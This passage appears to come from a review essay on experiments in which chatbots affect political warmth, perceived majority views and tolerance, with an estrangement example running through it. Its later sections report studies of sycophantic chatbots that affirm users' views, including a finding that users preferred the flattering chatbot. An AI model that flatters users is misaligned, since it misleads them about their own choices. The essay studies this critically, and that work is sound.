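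When an opponent disagreed, people felt 2.3 points warmer towards the other party. This effect disappeared when the researchers left out participants who had misidentified the chatbot's position, so it is the least reliable of the three.

People whose chatbot came from the other party said how willing they were to talk to that party, while the comparison group said how willing they were to talk to their own. Most people presumably preferred talking to their own side before the experiment began, so the first group's lower figures don't show that the chat made anyone less willing.

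The experiment also had no group that didn't chat. Chatting with an ally who agrees may increase polarization, which would make the other chats look more beneficial than they were.

### One voice for a whole party

People who talked to a chatbot opponent that agreed with them placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view than the comparison group did. The chatbot users' own views hardly changed. This is stronger evidence that a short chat can change what people believe a group thinks than the study of environmental attitudes provides, because Kim and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random.

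Participants drew this conclusion about millions of people from one chatbot that claimed to belong to a party. This makes it more plausible that users also assume that a single chatbot's moral verdict is the common view. However, an ordinary chatbot doesn't claim to belong to the public, and users may not see it as representing anyone.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again. The differences in warmth had disappeared, but people whose ally had disagreed with them still placed their own party 3.9 points further from their own view than the comparison group did, down from 5.4 points just after the chat. They seem to have remembered that their party was divided. If beliefs about a moral majority last as long, a user could go on thinking for weeks that nearly everyone condemns estrangement, even after any irritation with the cousin has passed.

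### Warmth and tolerance

In both sets of experiments, people warmed most clearly to opponents who agreed with them more than they had expected. This may not mean that they became more tolerant, since tolerance means putting up with views one rejects. A Democrat who learns that Republicans also worry about wasting resources has less to tolerate, but may be no more patient with a Republican who opposes every environmental law.

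Most of the outcomes therefore measure something other than tolerance. Ratings of the other party measure outgroup warmth, and the gap between the ratings of the two parties measures affective polarization. Estimates of each party's views measure how accurately people perceive those views and how far apart they think the parties are.

Choosing to talk to a real opponent is a closer measure of tolerance, but it doesn't show how people would treat the opponent in the conversation or whether they would respect that person's rights.

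Kim and colleagues did measure something close to rights by asking participants to rate their support for political violence and for undemocratic practices against the other party. None of the chats meaningfully changed these ratings, although warmth towards the other party did change. Most ratings were below 20 out of 100, so support had little room to fall, but it had plenty of room to rise and did not.

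Other chatbot experiments mostly measure people's positions on an issue. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people, in which a chatbot argued against people's most polarized views and made those views less extreme. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a similar result by Walter, who had people talk to GPT-4o for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. The effect weakened but persisted a month later. Wright and Pölzler's surveys linked strong conviction to intolerance, so people with milder views may find dissenters easier to accept, but neither chatbot result shows this.

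In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues compared chatbot conversations about immigration with ones about smartphones among 1,108 Americans. The conversations about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants may have objected to immigrants' legal status, but undocumented immigrants don't necessarily disagree with them about anything, so the study didn't measure attitudes towards dissenters.

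### Describing opponents and describing a majority

Chatbots that describe people's opponents could easily have the opposite effect from chatbots that describe majority opinion. When Democrats talk to a chatbot that speaks for Republicans, they learn about people they disagree with, and learning about opponents often shows people that the two sides differ less than they had assumed. A chatbot that says "most people think it is wrong to cut off a parent" instead makes someone who has done so look more unusual.

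The closest equivalent to the political experiments would be a chatbot that speaks as a typical person who has cut off a parent. It might describe years of trying to reconcile and the guilt that followed. A user who had imagined such people as selfish might then think better of the cousin. Even if that worked, we still wouldn't know what happens when a chatbot says that most people condemn her.

The two kinds of message also put users in different positions. Everyone in the political experiments had a party of their own, whatever the chatbot said about the other one. A chatbot that makes a majority claim tells some users that they are in the minority. A user who defends the cousin and hears that most people condemn her might stop defending her, or might become less tolerant of the majority.

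Researchers who test majority claims could borrow a choice task from Lira Luttges and colleagues. After a chat with or without such a claim, participants would choose between a short conversation with someone who had cut off a parent and a dull task of the same length. The researchers should focus on participants who said before the chat that estrangement was wrong, since people who don't disapprove of it have nothing to tolerate.

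### Preparing for an argument with a chatbot

Chatbots can also affect how people talk to one another afterwards. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Depending on the group, the chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed, or gave one argument for each side. The students then discussed the same question online with a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreeing with them at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

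| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Replies to the person that expressed agreement | Replies that expressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% | 12% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% | 14% |

When someone challenged them, people whose chatbot had always agreed with them used the most agreeable language. Song and colleagues suggest that they had picked up the chatbot's manner. A chatbot that disagreed with people changed more minds, but they trusted it less, and it didn't noticeably make them more argumentative.

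The statistics make the difference in language look more certain than it is. The researchers compared 502 replies as if each were independent, although each person wrote about six, so a few very agreeable people could have had a large influence. People may also have written "I agree" out of politeness or because they had given in. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone respected the other person's right to disagree. Few people have strong personal convictions about the topic it used, so the results may not apply to a quarrel about a parent.

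### Weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral, while a control group had none. The researchers chose topics that involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship.

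At the end of the experiment, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think comparing the two made human company less satisfying.

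Satisfaction with company also doesn't measure tolerance. Participants rated their social life as a whole, including time with people who agreed with them. Someone may also find a conversation with the cousin tiring and still treat her well. People who find human conversation less rewarding may eventually avoid difficult conversations, but three weeks was too short to show this.

Two other results are more relevant to dissent, and both are reassuring. The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce intellectual humility, which was associated with lower intolerance in Wright and Pölzler's third survey. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. This makes it a little more likely that the critical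 advice, not the flattery, caused the difference in willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Interfaces that show several viewpoints

If users mistake one confident answer for the common view, a chatbot could show them several answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots present several characters at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. Each would answer the same question, and the user would have to weigh their answers. This is partly meant to keep a single authoritative voice from hiding how contested a question is.

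This might make users more tolerant. In the Dutch survey by Verkuyten and colleagues, people who recognised the other side's arguments tended to be more tolerant. A user who reads a sympathetic case for estrangement next to a critical one would find it harder to assume that the cousin had no reasons.

But Ghosh and colleagues review other people's research and have no data from users of such an interface. Some of the studies they cite found that chatbots can improve students' reflection by asking probing questions, but those chatbots each used a single voice, and the studies weren't about tolerance. Ghosh and colleagues say that researchers have mostly used automated measures or expert ratings to test systems for expressing diverse values, and they call for direct comparisons with ordinary chatbots.

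The most relevant experiment Ghosh and colleagues cite is an earlier one by Song and colleagues, in which several AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. They take this partly as support for showing people several perspectives. But Song and colleagues describe the result as a tendency to conform when the agents made similar arguments. That supports Ghosh and colleagues' own warning that characters who mostly agree could increase the pressure to conform.

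Even a well-balanced set of characters could mislead users about what other people think. If two characters defend an act and two condemn it, the user may assume that the public is evenly split, when 95 percent of people might condemn it. This mistake might make users kinder to the cousin in the estrangement case, but it would make selling children, an intolerable act, look like a matter of reasonable debate. Designers could reduce the problem by showing survey figures beside the arguments, where good surveys exist, and by telling users that the number of characters on each side doesn't show how many people hold that view.

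Many users may not want a chatbot to present several viewpoints. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one and a neutral one that presented multiple perspectives. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to.
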